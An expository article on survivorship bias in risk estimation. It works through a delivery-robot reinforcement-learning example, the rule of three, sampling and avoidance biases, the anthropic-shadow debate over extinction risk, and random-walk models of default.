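# Survivorship bias in risk estimates learned from experience that ended before catastrophe

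## What a survivor's record leaves out

Survivorship bias is the error of treating data from survivors as if they came from everyone who started. It matters for estimates of fatal risk because an agent that learns from its own experience can learn only while it exists. Its record may contain breakdowns and near collisions but never its own destruction, so an estimate based on that record can understate the chance of catastrophe. The same problem occurs in medicine, finance and military statistics when failures drop out of the data before anyone counts them.

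Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, illustrate the problem with a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for every time step. It can take a direct route of 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys it, or a safe route of 20 steps that avoids the crowd. A completed direct trip earns 90 points, and the chance of destruction lowers the average to about 89. A safe trip always earns 80. The direct route therefore looks better per trip, but a robot that keeps taking it will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

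If nobody has told the robot about the 1%, it has to work out the risk from its own trips. A robot that survives 100 direct trips has a record of 100 deliveries and no destructions, whatever the true risk. About 37% of robots survive that long if the risk is 1% per trip (0.99 to the power of 100), about 0.6% if it is 5%, and all of them if there is no risk.

This section uses some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that the example comes from. An agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, here the robot. A policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "always take the direct route". An episode is one self-contained run of activity. *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and the agent ordinarily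 then starts another, keeping what it has learned. Ruin is an outcome after which the agent no longer acts or learns. A trial is one exposure to the risk, here one trip by the direct route. The tail of a distribution of outcomes is its rare, extreme end, which for the direct route is the one trip in a hundred that ends in destruction.

It also helps to distinguish three numbers. The event chance, p, is the true probability that the dangerous event happens in one trial. The survival chance, q, is the probability that the agent survives the event, so 1 − q is the event's lethality. For the robot, the event is an attack in the crowd, with p = 0.01 and q = 0. A crowd that attacked on 2% of trips and destroyed the robot in half of those attacks would be equally deadly per trip, since p(1 − q) is again 0.01, but some surviving robots would have recorded attacks. The agent needs to know p, but the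 number it can compute is the observed frequency, f, which is the share of trials in the record in which the event occurred.

A catastrophe can be missing from the record because it is rare and the sample is small (rarity), because those who experienced it did not survive (selection), or because the agent stopped trying the option where it happens (avoidance). More data of the same kind fixes rarity but not selection, and it helps with avoidance only if the agent keeps returning to that option.

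### Rarity

Suppose the crowd only knocks the robot over, with a 1% chance per trip, and the robot gets up again. After 20 trips, 82% of robots have never fallen and have f = 0. The others have fallen at least once, so their f is at least 5%, five times the true risk. The average f across all the robots is exactly 1%, so the method is unbiased even though f is too low for most robots.

Small samples of rare events are generally lopsided in this way. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a distribution in which an event has probability 0.1. The expected count is two, but 392 people see the event once or never, 285 see it exactly twice and 323 see it more than twice.

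They also ran the experiment on students, who could learn about each pair of gambles only by pressing two buttons. Students could press as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for real money. The median number of presses per problem was 15, and 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. One button paid 32 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and 18 of the 25 students who faced it never saw the 32. The students' choices reflected what they had seen. When the rare outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected took the gamble 92% of the time, against 50% for those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

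Some of this comes from how people make choices rather than from the samples they see. Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008) found that even with large samples, people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they read a description of them, though the gap is smaller. The sampling error itself goes away with enough trips. After 500, fewer than 1% of robots in the knock-over version would have no recorded fall.

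### The rule of three

An empty record still limits how large p can plausibly be. The usual method for finding the limit is the rule of three: if n independent trials contain no events, 3/n is roughly a 95% upper bound on p. The bound is the value of p at which the chance of no event in n trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 100 trips the bound is 3%, or 2.95% without the approximations.

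In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of endoscopic operations with no deaths or even no complications. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital case with the same numbers as the robot's. None of 100 low-risk patients in beds without heart monitors had a cardiac arrest in six months. Under the rule, the risk could still be as high as 3%, which a hospital might well find too high to ignore.

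The bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging, given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. For the new agent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk, and the observed frequency is zero. Neither figure is much use for choosing between the two agents. The paper instead starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about p before the data came in. This prior has a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that p is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without a serious reaction, the mean falls to 0.022%, and there is a 95% chance that p is below 0.11%.

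The result depends heavily on the prior because a record with no events contains so little information. Even among the priors that statisticians use to express ignorance, the 95th percentile of the estimated risk after 20 clean trials ranges from almost zero to 13%. So a robot with 20 clean trips and no other knowledge of crowds would get an estimate that mostly reflects its prior.

Using the upper bound is not always cautious either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, about a third of the 5.3% given by the authors' best estimate of that rate. In drug safety, regulators have companies use the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale, and *Exploring the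 scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the assigned frequency can also exceed the real one.

All of this assumes that the event would have been recorded if it had happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no adverse events" report to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, in how many patients and for how long. For the robot, looking more thoroughly would not be enough to solve the problem.

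### Selection

The robot could never have recorded its own destruction. Statisticians call this kind of filtering truncation. *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (2026) gives the example of a medical study that patients can enter only if they survive until enrolment, so those who die in the three years before it are absent from the data. This is worse than a missing value, because the analyst has no row at all for those patients. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) cites the textbook case, the study of damaged aircraft, where analysts see only the damage that still let a plane return.

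More data of the same kind does not help. With q = 0, a surviving robot has f = 0 after 100 trips and after 1,000. Adding more robots does not help either if only the survivors report. Suppose 1,000 robots have each survived 100 direct trips at the true risk of 1%. Their records show 100,000 trips and no destructions, so someone naively applying the rule of three would put p below 0.003%. But the company would have had to send out about 2,700 robots to end up with those 1,000 survivors, and the records omit the other 1,700, whose destruction is the evidence of the risk.

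The same bias can affect a single careful robot. If 1,000 robots set out on a route with a 5% risk of destruction per trip, about six will complete 100 trips. Each of the six will compute an upper bound of 3% on the risk, which is too low. The rule's 95% guarantee still holds because it covers all 1,000 robots, including the 994 that were destroyed and whose records are missing. An owner who picked one robot in advance and watched it from the depot could use the rule safely, since the owner would have seen a loss. Whether the surviving robot may reason in the same way is disputed.

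Experience can be truncated without a literal death. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes software that learns to scale capacity on a mobile network from only the successful, deployed configurations. Because its training data omit the configurations that failed, the software overestimates how robust its choices are. A standard remedy is to weight each retained case by the inverse of its chance of being retained. If a robot's chance of surviving an attack, q, were known to be 0.5, each survived attack would count as two. If q were 0, there would be no survived attacks to weight, so the remedy could not be applied.

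### Avoidance

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, but will not jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect after this cat in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A learner that repeats what has worked will retry options it overrates and correct its mistake, but it seldom returns to options it underrates, so the errors that last are mostly pessimistic. Denrell and March found that this bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options.

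In the knock-over version of the example, a robot might fall on its second direct trip, which would make its f 50%. If it then switches to the safe route for good, its f will stay at 50%, even though the true p is 1%.

The bias can arise even if the learner keeps sampling the option after a bad start. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) works out a case with two rounds of sampling, where payoffs have a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks, in expectation, to 1/6 because ten new samples dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Across all learners, the final average has a mean of −0.141 instead of zero, and 59% of learners end up with an average below zero. If the learner takes no further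 samples after a bad start, Denrell's formula gives a mean of −0.235.

This bias does not depend on faulty reasoning, since the learner only takes averages. Bayesian learners, who update a prior by the rules of probability, do better in one respect, because their beliefs average out to the mean of the prior. But in Denrell's normal-distribution case, most of them still end up with estimates below that mean when a good start leads to a larger sample.

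How much additional data helps depends on whether the learner keeps sampling. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that sample averages never come out too high in expectation, and usually come out too low, under a broad class of rules that favour options with good results so far. They then simulated two such rules on three options. The greedy rule always picks the option with the best average so far, and its underestimate of the truly best option levelled off but persisted. The upper-confidence-bound rule gives extra credit to options with few tries, and its bias on the best option soon went to zero. The inferior options could stay underrated for a long time under both rules.

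Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) show in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* that under UCB1, a standard upper-confidence-bound rule, the bias measured in standard errors shrinks only as 1/√(log T), where T is the number of trials. Going from a thousand trials to a million cuts it by about 30%. The bias is much smaller for an option that is the single best one. Rules that explore more have less bias, but they give up more reward along the way. A robot that risks only a fall can accept that loss, but if the crowd might destroy it, going back to check could end the record.

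The rarity of bad outcomes can make a gamble more attractive, while avoidance after a bad outcome can make people choose it less. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students in Kyoto choose 400 times between a sure 3 points and a gamble that paid 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is better on average, at 3.2 points. Small samples should make it look even better, because they tend to miss the zeros, while the hot stove effect should drive people away from it. The students took the gamble 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment, and Fujikawa concluded that the two effects roughly cancelled. This is a reasonable reading of the average, but individual rates ranged from 0 to 100%. Three students chose the gamble once in 400 rounds and never again, which is consistent with the hot stove effect.

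Avoidance and selection also bias risk estimates in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, because they affect different harms. An agent can become too pessimistic only about harms it survives. The robot might avoid a street for years because someone once knocked it over there, yet keep using another street where someone will eventually destroy it.

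## How conditioning on survival changes frequencies and tail measures

The true event chance p and the chance q of surviving an event determine how far selection lowers the observed frequency. Suppose 1,000 robots each make one trip through the crowd that attacks on 2% of trips and destroys the robot in half of those attacks. On average, 980 robots meet no attack and 20 do, and 10 of those 20 return. The depot then has 990 records, 10 of which contain an attack. The frequency among survivors is 10/990, or 1.01%, about half the true 2%.

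The general formula comes from the same count. A share 1 − p of all trips has no event, and the robot survives them all. A share p has an event, and the robot survives a fraction q of these, which makes pq of all trips. The survivors therefore account for 1 − p + pq of the trips, and the event frequency expected among them, p0, is

p0 = pq / (1 − p + pq).

Other dangers do not change the result if they destroy robots equally often on trips with and without the event, because that loss cancels out of the fraction.

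### The overconfidence parameter

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, derive this formula from Bayes's rule, with survival as the evidence, and apply it to natural disasters that could have ended humanity. Their "anthropic shadow" is the set of past catastrophes that no present observer could find in their own history, because the catastrophe would have prevented the observer. They call the ratio of the true chance to the survivors' frequency the overconfidence parameter:

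p / p0 = (1 − p + pq) / q.

Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, which erupted in Sumatra 74,000 years ago and, on one speculative account, reduced the human population to about 1,000. They suppose that such an eruption has a 0.5 chance of happening in a million years and that humanity has a 0.1 chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets like this, 500 would have no eruption, and 50 of the other 500 would still have people. Then 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9.1%, would have an eruption in their past, so the actual probability of an eruption is 5.5 times the frequency among inhabited planets.

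Both inputs are illustrative assumptions, so 5.5 is not an estimate of how much geologists understate volcanic risk. It is also an average over planets. People on any one planet find either an eruption or no eruption in their million years, so none of them would arrive at 9.1% from their own history.

The ratio can also be written as p + (1 − p)/q, which shows that it lies between 1 and 1/q. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had already pointed out the lower bound. For rare events the ratio is almost exactly 1/q, so it depends on how lethal the event is and hardly at all on how rare it is.

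| True event chance p | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 99.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 9.1 | 90.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

A frequency can be wrong by a large factor but a small absolute amount. Conditioning on survival cannot shift any frequency by more than the chance of destruction. In the 2% crowd, where the robot has a 1% chance of destruction per trip, the shift is 0.99 percentage points. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.1, survivors see the event about a tenth as often as it occurs, but the difference is 0.09 percentage points. Whether that is small enough to ignore depends on how bad destruction would be.

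As q approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, and at q = 0 the survivors' frequency is zero for every p below 1. Ćirković and colleagues use the q = 0 case against a safety argument for particle colliders. Hut and Rees argued in 1983 that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than colliders could reach, without triggering a collapse of the vacuum. But a collapse would have left nobody on Earth to report it, so Ćirković and colleagues think the Earth's long survival should not reassure us.

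That last step is the controversial one. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay that rejects the correction, calls the claim about average frequencies "certainly true". But both that essay and Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* deny that a survivor should therefore raise its own estimate.

### Longer records

The ratio stays the same however long the record is. The chance that an agent survives n independent trials and records exactly k events is

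C(n, k) × (pq)ᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k events among n trials. Adding this up over every possible k gives the chance of surviving all n trials, (1 − p + pq)ⁿ. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the distribution of k among survivors:

C(n, k) × p0ᵏ × (1 − p0)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This is the binomial distribution that would apply to a record without selection, with p0 in place of p. The observed frequency f therefore converges to p0 as the record grows.

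More data makes the wrong answer look more certain. A robot that has survived 100 trips through the 2% crowd will have recorded about one attack, which is compatible with a true chance of 2%. A hundred such survivors will together have recorded about 101 attacks in 10,000 trips. The usual 95% interval then runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, well below the true 2%.

The attack counts also don't distinguish between crowds that differ greatly in danger. Survivors would record attacks on 1.01% of trips in the crowd just described, in a crowd that attacked on 1.01% of trips and never destroyed the robot, and in one that attacked on 9.3% of trips and destroyed the robot in nine out of ten attacks. The chance of destruction per trip is 1% in the first crowd, zero in the second and 8.3% in the third. Calculating p from p0 requires q, which has to come from a source other than the survivors' counts.

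All this assumes that every robot faces the same p and q. If p and q vary between robots, a longer record can make the bias worse. Suppose half of a fleet works on routes with a 1% risk of destruction per trip and half on routes with a 5% risk, for an average risk of 3% at the start. After 100 trips, about 37% of the first half and 0.6% of the second half survive. About 98% of the survivors come from the safer routes, and the survivors' average risk per trip is about 1.1%.

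### Severity

Most dangers vary in severity, and the worse ones are harder to survive. The reasoning above for events that either happen or don't also applies at each level of severity, so survivors see events of a given severity in proportion to their true frequency multiplied by the chance of surviving them.

Suppose that in every 1,000 trips, robots have 100 minor accidents, 10 serious ones and 1 catastrophic one. They survive all of the minor accidents, half of the serious ones and none of the catastrophic ones. Six robots are therefore lost, so we calculate the survivors' accident rates from the 994 completed trips.

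| Grade | True rate per 1,000 trips | Survival chance | Rate per 1,000 trips in survivors' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 100 | 1 | 100.6 |
| Serious | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Worst | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who knows that the worst grade of accident must be missing from survivors' records might estimate its rate from the other two grades. In those records, serious accidents are twenty times rarer than minor ones, although each grade is actually ten times rarer than the one below it. Continuing the recorded trend puts the worst grade at about 0.25 per 1,000 trips, a quarter of the true rate.

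The extrapolation fails because half of the serious accidents are missing from the survivors' records, as well as all of the worst ones, and nobody can tell from those records that the serious ones are missing. The empty row at the bottom of the table does not cause the error. If robots survived every serious accident, the trend would correctly give 1 per 1,000 for the worst grade, even though nobody had ever recorded an accident of that grade.

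Many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which frequency falls by a fixed factor each time severity grows by a fixed factor. If the chance of survival also falls as a power of severity, the product of the two is a steeper power law. The survivors' data would then still lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a test of how well a power law fits them would not reveal the bias.

Ćirković and colleagues make the same point about impact craters. Nobody will find the crater of an asteroid 100 km across that hit the Earth in the last million years, because an impact of that size would have left no one to find it. Extending the distribution of known craters into that range therefore gives a rate that is, in their words, "artificially suppressed". They acknowledge that for asteroids, counts of the objects still in orbit are a better source than craters. For other dangers, correcting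 the extrapolation requires a different outside source or some knowledge of how lethal each grade of severity is.

It is sometimes reasonable to ignore survivorship bias. A study of deaths in war in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) does not adjust for survivorship before 1960, on the grounds that the chance of a conflict affecting all of humanity was negligible until then. This amounts to treating q as practically 1 for every war that could have happened in that period. The book adds that the risk has been considerably higher since, especially because of nuclear weapons. The absence of a war that killed everyone is therefore weaker evidence for the decades after 1960 than for the centuries before.

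### The mean, quantiles and CVaR

An agent choosing between routes needs a summary of the possible outcomes, and the most common summary is the mean. The effect of selection on a mean follows a simple rule:

mean among survivors = true mean + (covariance with survival) / (chance of survival).

The covariance is positive when high values go together with survival. If it is zero, the survivors' mean is correct. A robot that survives could therefore accurately estimate how long its trips take on average if slow and fast trips are equally dangerous.

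*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this rule for online advertising, where an advertisement "survives" if it passes a series of filters. In measurements on a live system, one model's relevance scores were off by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points on average when the model produced them, but by about 8 points among the advertisements that survived filtering. Almost all of the increase came from the filters, which used information about relevance that the scores did not reflect.

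For the delivery robot the covariance is large, because destruction, the outcome that matters most, never occurs together with survival. In the example from Baumann and colleagues, suppose the owner counts destruction as −10,000 points. The true mean of the direct route is then 0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −10.9 points, far below the safe route's 80, although the survivors' mean for the direct route is 90.

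A cautious owner might look at the bad outcomes instead. A quantile is the value that marks off a stated share of the worst cases. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome within that share. For the direct route, the worst 5% of trips consist of the 1% that end in destruction and another 4% that earn 90 points. The 5% CVaR is therefore

(0.01 × −10,000 + 0.04 × 90) / 0.05 = −1,928.

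| Measure for the direct route | All trips | Survivors' record |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −10.9 | 90 |
| 5% quantile | 90 | 90 |
| 0.5% quantile | −10,000 | 90 |
| 5% CVaR | −1,928 | 90 |
| 1% CVaR | −10,000 | 90 |

The 5% quantile does not reflect the danger even when the data are complete, because destruction happens on only 1% of trips. CVaR does better because it averages all outcomes beyond the quantile, but it can include only outcomes in the record. An agent that switched from the mean to CVaR out of caution, and calculated it from its own trips, would still prefer the direct route by 90 to 80. A stricter level, such as the worst 1% or 0.1%, would make no difference.

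When outcomes vary more than they do here, selection also changes which cases count as the worst. If the 1% of trips that end in destruction are missing from the record, the worst 5% of recorded trips lie between the 1% and 5.95% marks of the full distribution, counting from the worst outcome. This barely changes a survivor's estimate of the median, but the survivor's estimate of the worst one case in a thousand is a value from near the 1.1% mark.

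The median is safe only over short periods. If we measure outcomes over each robot's first 69 direct trips instead of a single trip, slightly more than half of all robots are destroyed. The median outcome is then destruction, while every survivor has earned 6,210 points.

The comparison depends on the assumption that destruction scores −10,000 points. The direct route would have the higher mean if destruction scored above −910. The owner has to get both the score for destruction and its frequency from a source other than the survivors' trips.

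### A random walk that never touched the barrier

Ruin often comes at the end of a gradual decline rather than in a single event. A company's assets, for instance, may rise and fall for years before they no longer cover its debts. The standard model is a random walk in which ruin occurs when the walk first touches a barrier.

Consider a gambler who wins or loses one point on each toss of a fair coin and is ruined at zero. With x points, the chance of reaching some distant target N before zero is x/N. To find how the coin appears to behave among gamblers who do reach the target, weight each toss by the chance of success from the position it leads to. The apparent chance of winning a toss comes out at

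½ × (x + 1)/x.

Among successful gamblers, the chance of winning the next toss is 100% at 1 point, because a gambler who lost that toss would be ruined and drop out of the group. The chance is 75% at 2 points and 55% at 10. Although the coin is fair, successful gamblers with x points gain an average of 1/x points per toss.

In the continuous version, the walk has a drift, its average movement per unit of time, and random fluctuations around it. *Conditioned diffusion processes with an absorbing boundary condition* (Monthus and Mazzolo, 2022) gives the general formula for the drift seen among survivors. If a walk has no drift of its own and its variance grows by 1 per unit of time, the walks that never touch the barrier appear to drift away from it at a rate of 1 divided by their distance from it.

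Paths that survive forever look identical whether the true drift is zero or toward the barrier, however fast the process is heading for ruin. If the true drift is away from the barrier, the drift among survivors is stronger than the true drift, but the difference shrinks as they get further from the barrier.

The apparent drift is also proportional to the variance, so a walk with twice the volatility has four times the apparent drift. This helps explain why analysts who look only at surviving securities will generally find a spurious relationship between return and total risk, as Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) showed in *Survival*. They also found that a surviving stock market has higher average returns near the beginning of its record than near the end, as one would expect if markets start close to the barrier and move away from it.

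Amaya, Boudreault and McLeish (2017), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of first-passage structural credit risk models*, calculated the size of the error for companies. In their example, a company defaults if its assets, which have a volatility of 30% a year, fall to 100. If it starts with assets of 150 and a true drift of 5% a year, it has a 17% chance of defaulting within a year. Among companies that survive the year, the average estimate of the drift is 13.5%, and using that average in the model gives a default risk of 11%.

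A longer record can make the bias much worse. For a company that starts with assets of 300 and a true drift of −10% a year, the survivors' average estimate is still close after one year, at −9.9%, because few such companies have failed by then. After ten years it is +1.8%. Amaya and colleagues prove that if the logarithm of asset value drifts downward, the survivors' estimate of that drift approaches zero as the record lengthens, however steep the true decline. If that drift is zero or upward, the bias eventually disappears.

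The obvious correction, fitting the model to the probability of the observed path given survival, overcorrects. For the early 1980s recession, it put a company's one-year default risk at 40%, compared with 15% without correction and 25% with Amaya and colleagues' adjusted method.

Survivorship biases estimates of volatility much less, because conditioning on survival changes the drift of the walk but not the size of its fluctuations. An analyst who observes the path often enough can still measure the volatility accurately. A survivor may therefore know its volatility precisely but be wrong about whether its underlying drift is upward or downward.

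How much this matters for real markets depends on how likely failure was to begin with. *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Li and Xu, 2002) argues that the bias in American stock returns could be large only if the market's prior chance of failing was unrealistically high. *Is the United States a Lucky Survivor?* (van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses data from other countries and attributes about a third of the extra return on American stocks over the past century to survivorship.

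## Whether a lone survivor should correct its own estimate

A robot that knows about survivorship bias might try to correct for it. Suppose it has survived 100 trips through a crowd and recorded one attack, so its observed frequency f is 1%. If it knows that half of all attacks are fatal, it could double its estimate of p to 2%.

Researchers who study human extinction have argued for two decades about whether such a correction is right. Like the robot, humanity has only one history to study, and no one would be left to study it if humans had gone extinct.

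### The case for a correction

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, sought an upper bound on how often cosmic disasters could occur. One such disaster is vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. They argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not show that such disasters are very rare, because observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. In their view, Earth's survival does not even seem to rule out that vacuum decay typically sterilises a region like ours every 10,000 years and that we have been extremely lucky.

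They looked instead for evidence that a disaster would have left intact. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, although this could have happened without killing anyone on Earth. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, so they used the date of Earth's formation instead. If decay were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they calculated with 95% confidence that the average time between sterilising events is at least 2.5 billion years. The limit does not cover disasters that humans cause.

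Ćirković and colleagues extended the argument to events that are likely but not certain to be fatal. They used the overconfidence parameter to measure how far the frequency survivors observe falls below the true frequency.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, accepted that a correction was needed but found that it was probably small. At a constant extinction rate of μ per year, humanity's chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. Surviving that long is a million times less likely at a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year than at a rate of 1 in 100 million. But a species may need a long time to develop language, writing and science before it can study its own past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore recalculated the likelihoods given that humanity had lasted long enough to produce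 observers.

The result depends on how observers arise. If they always take a fixed time τ to arise, the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ is the full 200,000 years, humanity's survival is no evidence about the extinction rate μ. If observers instead arise by chance at a constant rate, the upper limits on μ rise by less than a factor of two, however low that rate is.

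The limit rises so little because, when extinction comes quickly, any species that produces observers must do so quickly too. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and observers would typically take a million years to arise. The few species that produce observers before going extinct will then have taken about 1,000 years on average. Observers whose species has survived for 200,000 years can therefore still rule out a high extinction rate.

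Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it implausible that observers take a fixed time to arise. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be less than one in a hundred million. Anyone who allows for that much luck in surviving should also allow for some luck in how soon observers arise. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing was evidently not fixed.

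They add that the observer does not have to be conscious or biological. A machine would need the same correction if its ability to make an estimate were correlated with the quantity it was estimating.

### Why the two effects cancel

Thomas argues that no correction is needed. In his main example, Supervolcano, an eruption occurs before each generation with chance p, and life on Earth survives each eruption with chance q. Jack belongs to the nth generation and knows q. He learns from the geological record that eruptions came before a share f of the generations so far, and that none of them was fatal. Thomas concludes that if n is large, Jack should be confident that p is close to f, just as if he had tossed a coin n times and seen heads with frequency f.

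He argues that life's long survival is evidence that p is low, but that, given that life survived, the frequency f is evidence that p is higher than f. He concludes that these two effects cancel, so the estimate stays close to f.

The example from Ćirković and colleagues, where q = 0.1, illustrates the cancellation. Suppose Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods, so f = 1/11. A full correction multiplies this by 5.5 and gives p = 1/2. The table compares the two values of p.

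| | If p = 1/11 | If p = 1/2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 11 periods | 39.1% | 0.14% | 281 to 1 for p = 1/11 |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 9.9% | 38.6% | 3.9 to 1 for p = 1/2 |
| Chance of surviving with exactly one eruption | 3.86% | 0.054% | 72 to 1 for p = 1/11 |
| Chance of exactly one eruption if eruptions were harmless | 38.6% | 0.54% | 72 to 1 for p = 1/11 |

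If Jack takes his survival for granted and considers only the number of eruptions, he will favour p = 1/2 by about 4 to 1. But he was 281 times more likely to survive if p = 1/11 than if p = 1/2. Taking both into account, he should favour p = 1/11 by 72 to 1, exactly as if the eruptions had been harmless.

This works for any numbers. The chance of surviving n trials with exactly k events is, as before, C(n, k) × (pq)ᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Survival enters only through the factor qᵏ, the chance of surviving all k events. That factor is the same for every value of p, so it doesn't affect Jack's comparison of those values, and the best-supported value is k/n, which is f. The corrected estimate comes from dividing by the chance of surviving all n trials. That chance does depend on p, so the division removes the evidence that survival provides.

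Thomas compares this mistake to base-rate neglect, as when someone interprets a medical test without considering how common the disease is. If Jack knew that p was 1/2, he should expect a frequency of about 1/11 in his record. But finding a frequency of 1/11 does not mean he should infer that p = 1/2.

The same reasoning helps the robot distinguish among the three crowds in which survivors record attacks on 1.01% of trips. Its chance of surviving 100 trips is 100% in the harmless crowd, 37% in the crowd that attacks on 2% of trips, and about 1 in 6,000 in the deadliest. Surviving is therefore strong evidence against the deadliest crowd and weak evidence for the harmless crowd over the 2% crowd.

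Thomas applies the argument even when every eruption is fatal. Jack's record must then contain no eruptions, and Thomas thinks Jack should be confident that p is close to zero, whereas Ćirković and colleagues would have no confidence in such an estimate. An estimate of exactly zero will probably be too low, since p cannot be less than zero. But the same is true if someone sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row and estimates that its chance of heads is zero. The problem comes from the event's rarity, and a prior or an upper bound can deal with it in the usual way.

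Thomas makes the same criticism of the other two papers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the existence of observers as background knowledge, although it is evidence that extinction is rare. Humans know both that their species has lasted 200,000 years and that observers arose within that time. The probability of both is e^(−μt) multiplied by the probability that a species surviving for t years produces observers by then. The latter probability does not depend on μ, so the original likelihood needs no correction. For vacuum decay, his method gives a minimum average interval of about 4.5 billion years, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion.

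### How the sample was chosen

Survivors' data are sometimes as uninformative as the case for correction assumes. In an example from Thomas, David wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart, so he seeks out ten centenarians who follow it. None has had a fatal heart attack, but David learns little or nothing from this, because he could presumably have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people at random and all had lived to 100, their histories would have been good evidence for the diet.

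Thomas also imagines Sarah, who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, which is little evidence about whether the pond has smaller fish. But if she knew that someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be evidence that the pond had no small fish. Sarah could not have caught a small fish in either case, so Thomas concludes that evidence can be informative even when the observer could not have obtained different evidence.

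The robot's owner could make the same mistake as David. Suppose the owner sends 1,000 robots along one route, which is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 1% risk of destruction per trip. Later the owner looks for a robot that has completed 300 trips and examines its record. About 49 robots would get that far even on the risky route, so the owner would almost certainly find one either way. If the owner learns only that such a robot exists, the odds stay even.

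If the owner had instead chosen one robot before launch, its 300 safe trips would be strong evidence that the route is harmless. The robot would be certain to complete them on a harmless route but would have only a 4.9% chance of doing so on the risky one.

### Whether one's own survival counts

Humanity can study itself only if it has survived, although nobody selected it for study because it had survived. Thomas tests whether this condition matters by imagining a second observer, Jill, who lives on Mars, where people face no risk of extinction, and knows everything about Earth's history. She would still have existed if an eruption had ended life on Earth, so she can treat Earth's survival as ordinary evidence and should estimate that p is close to f.

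Jack and Jill can know the same history, and each can know that the other exists. Their evidence need differ only in that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why this should affect Jack's estimate of volcanic risk. Whatever p is, the shared evidence leaves the same two possibilities, that Jack is Jack or that he is Jill, and Thomas considers them equally likely.

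Thomas argues that Jack and Jill both have to find out that there were no fatal eruptions. One might object that Jack knows this without looking, but he infers it from the fact that Earth has an nth generation, and he could not have known in advance that he would be part of it.

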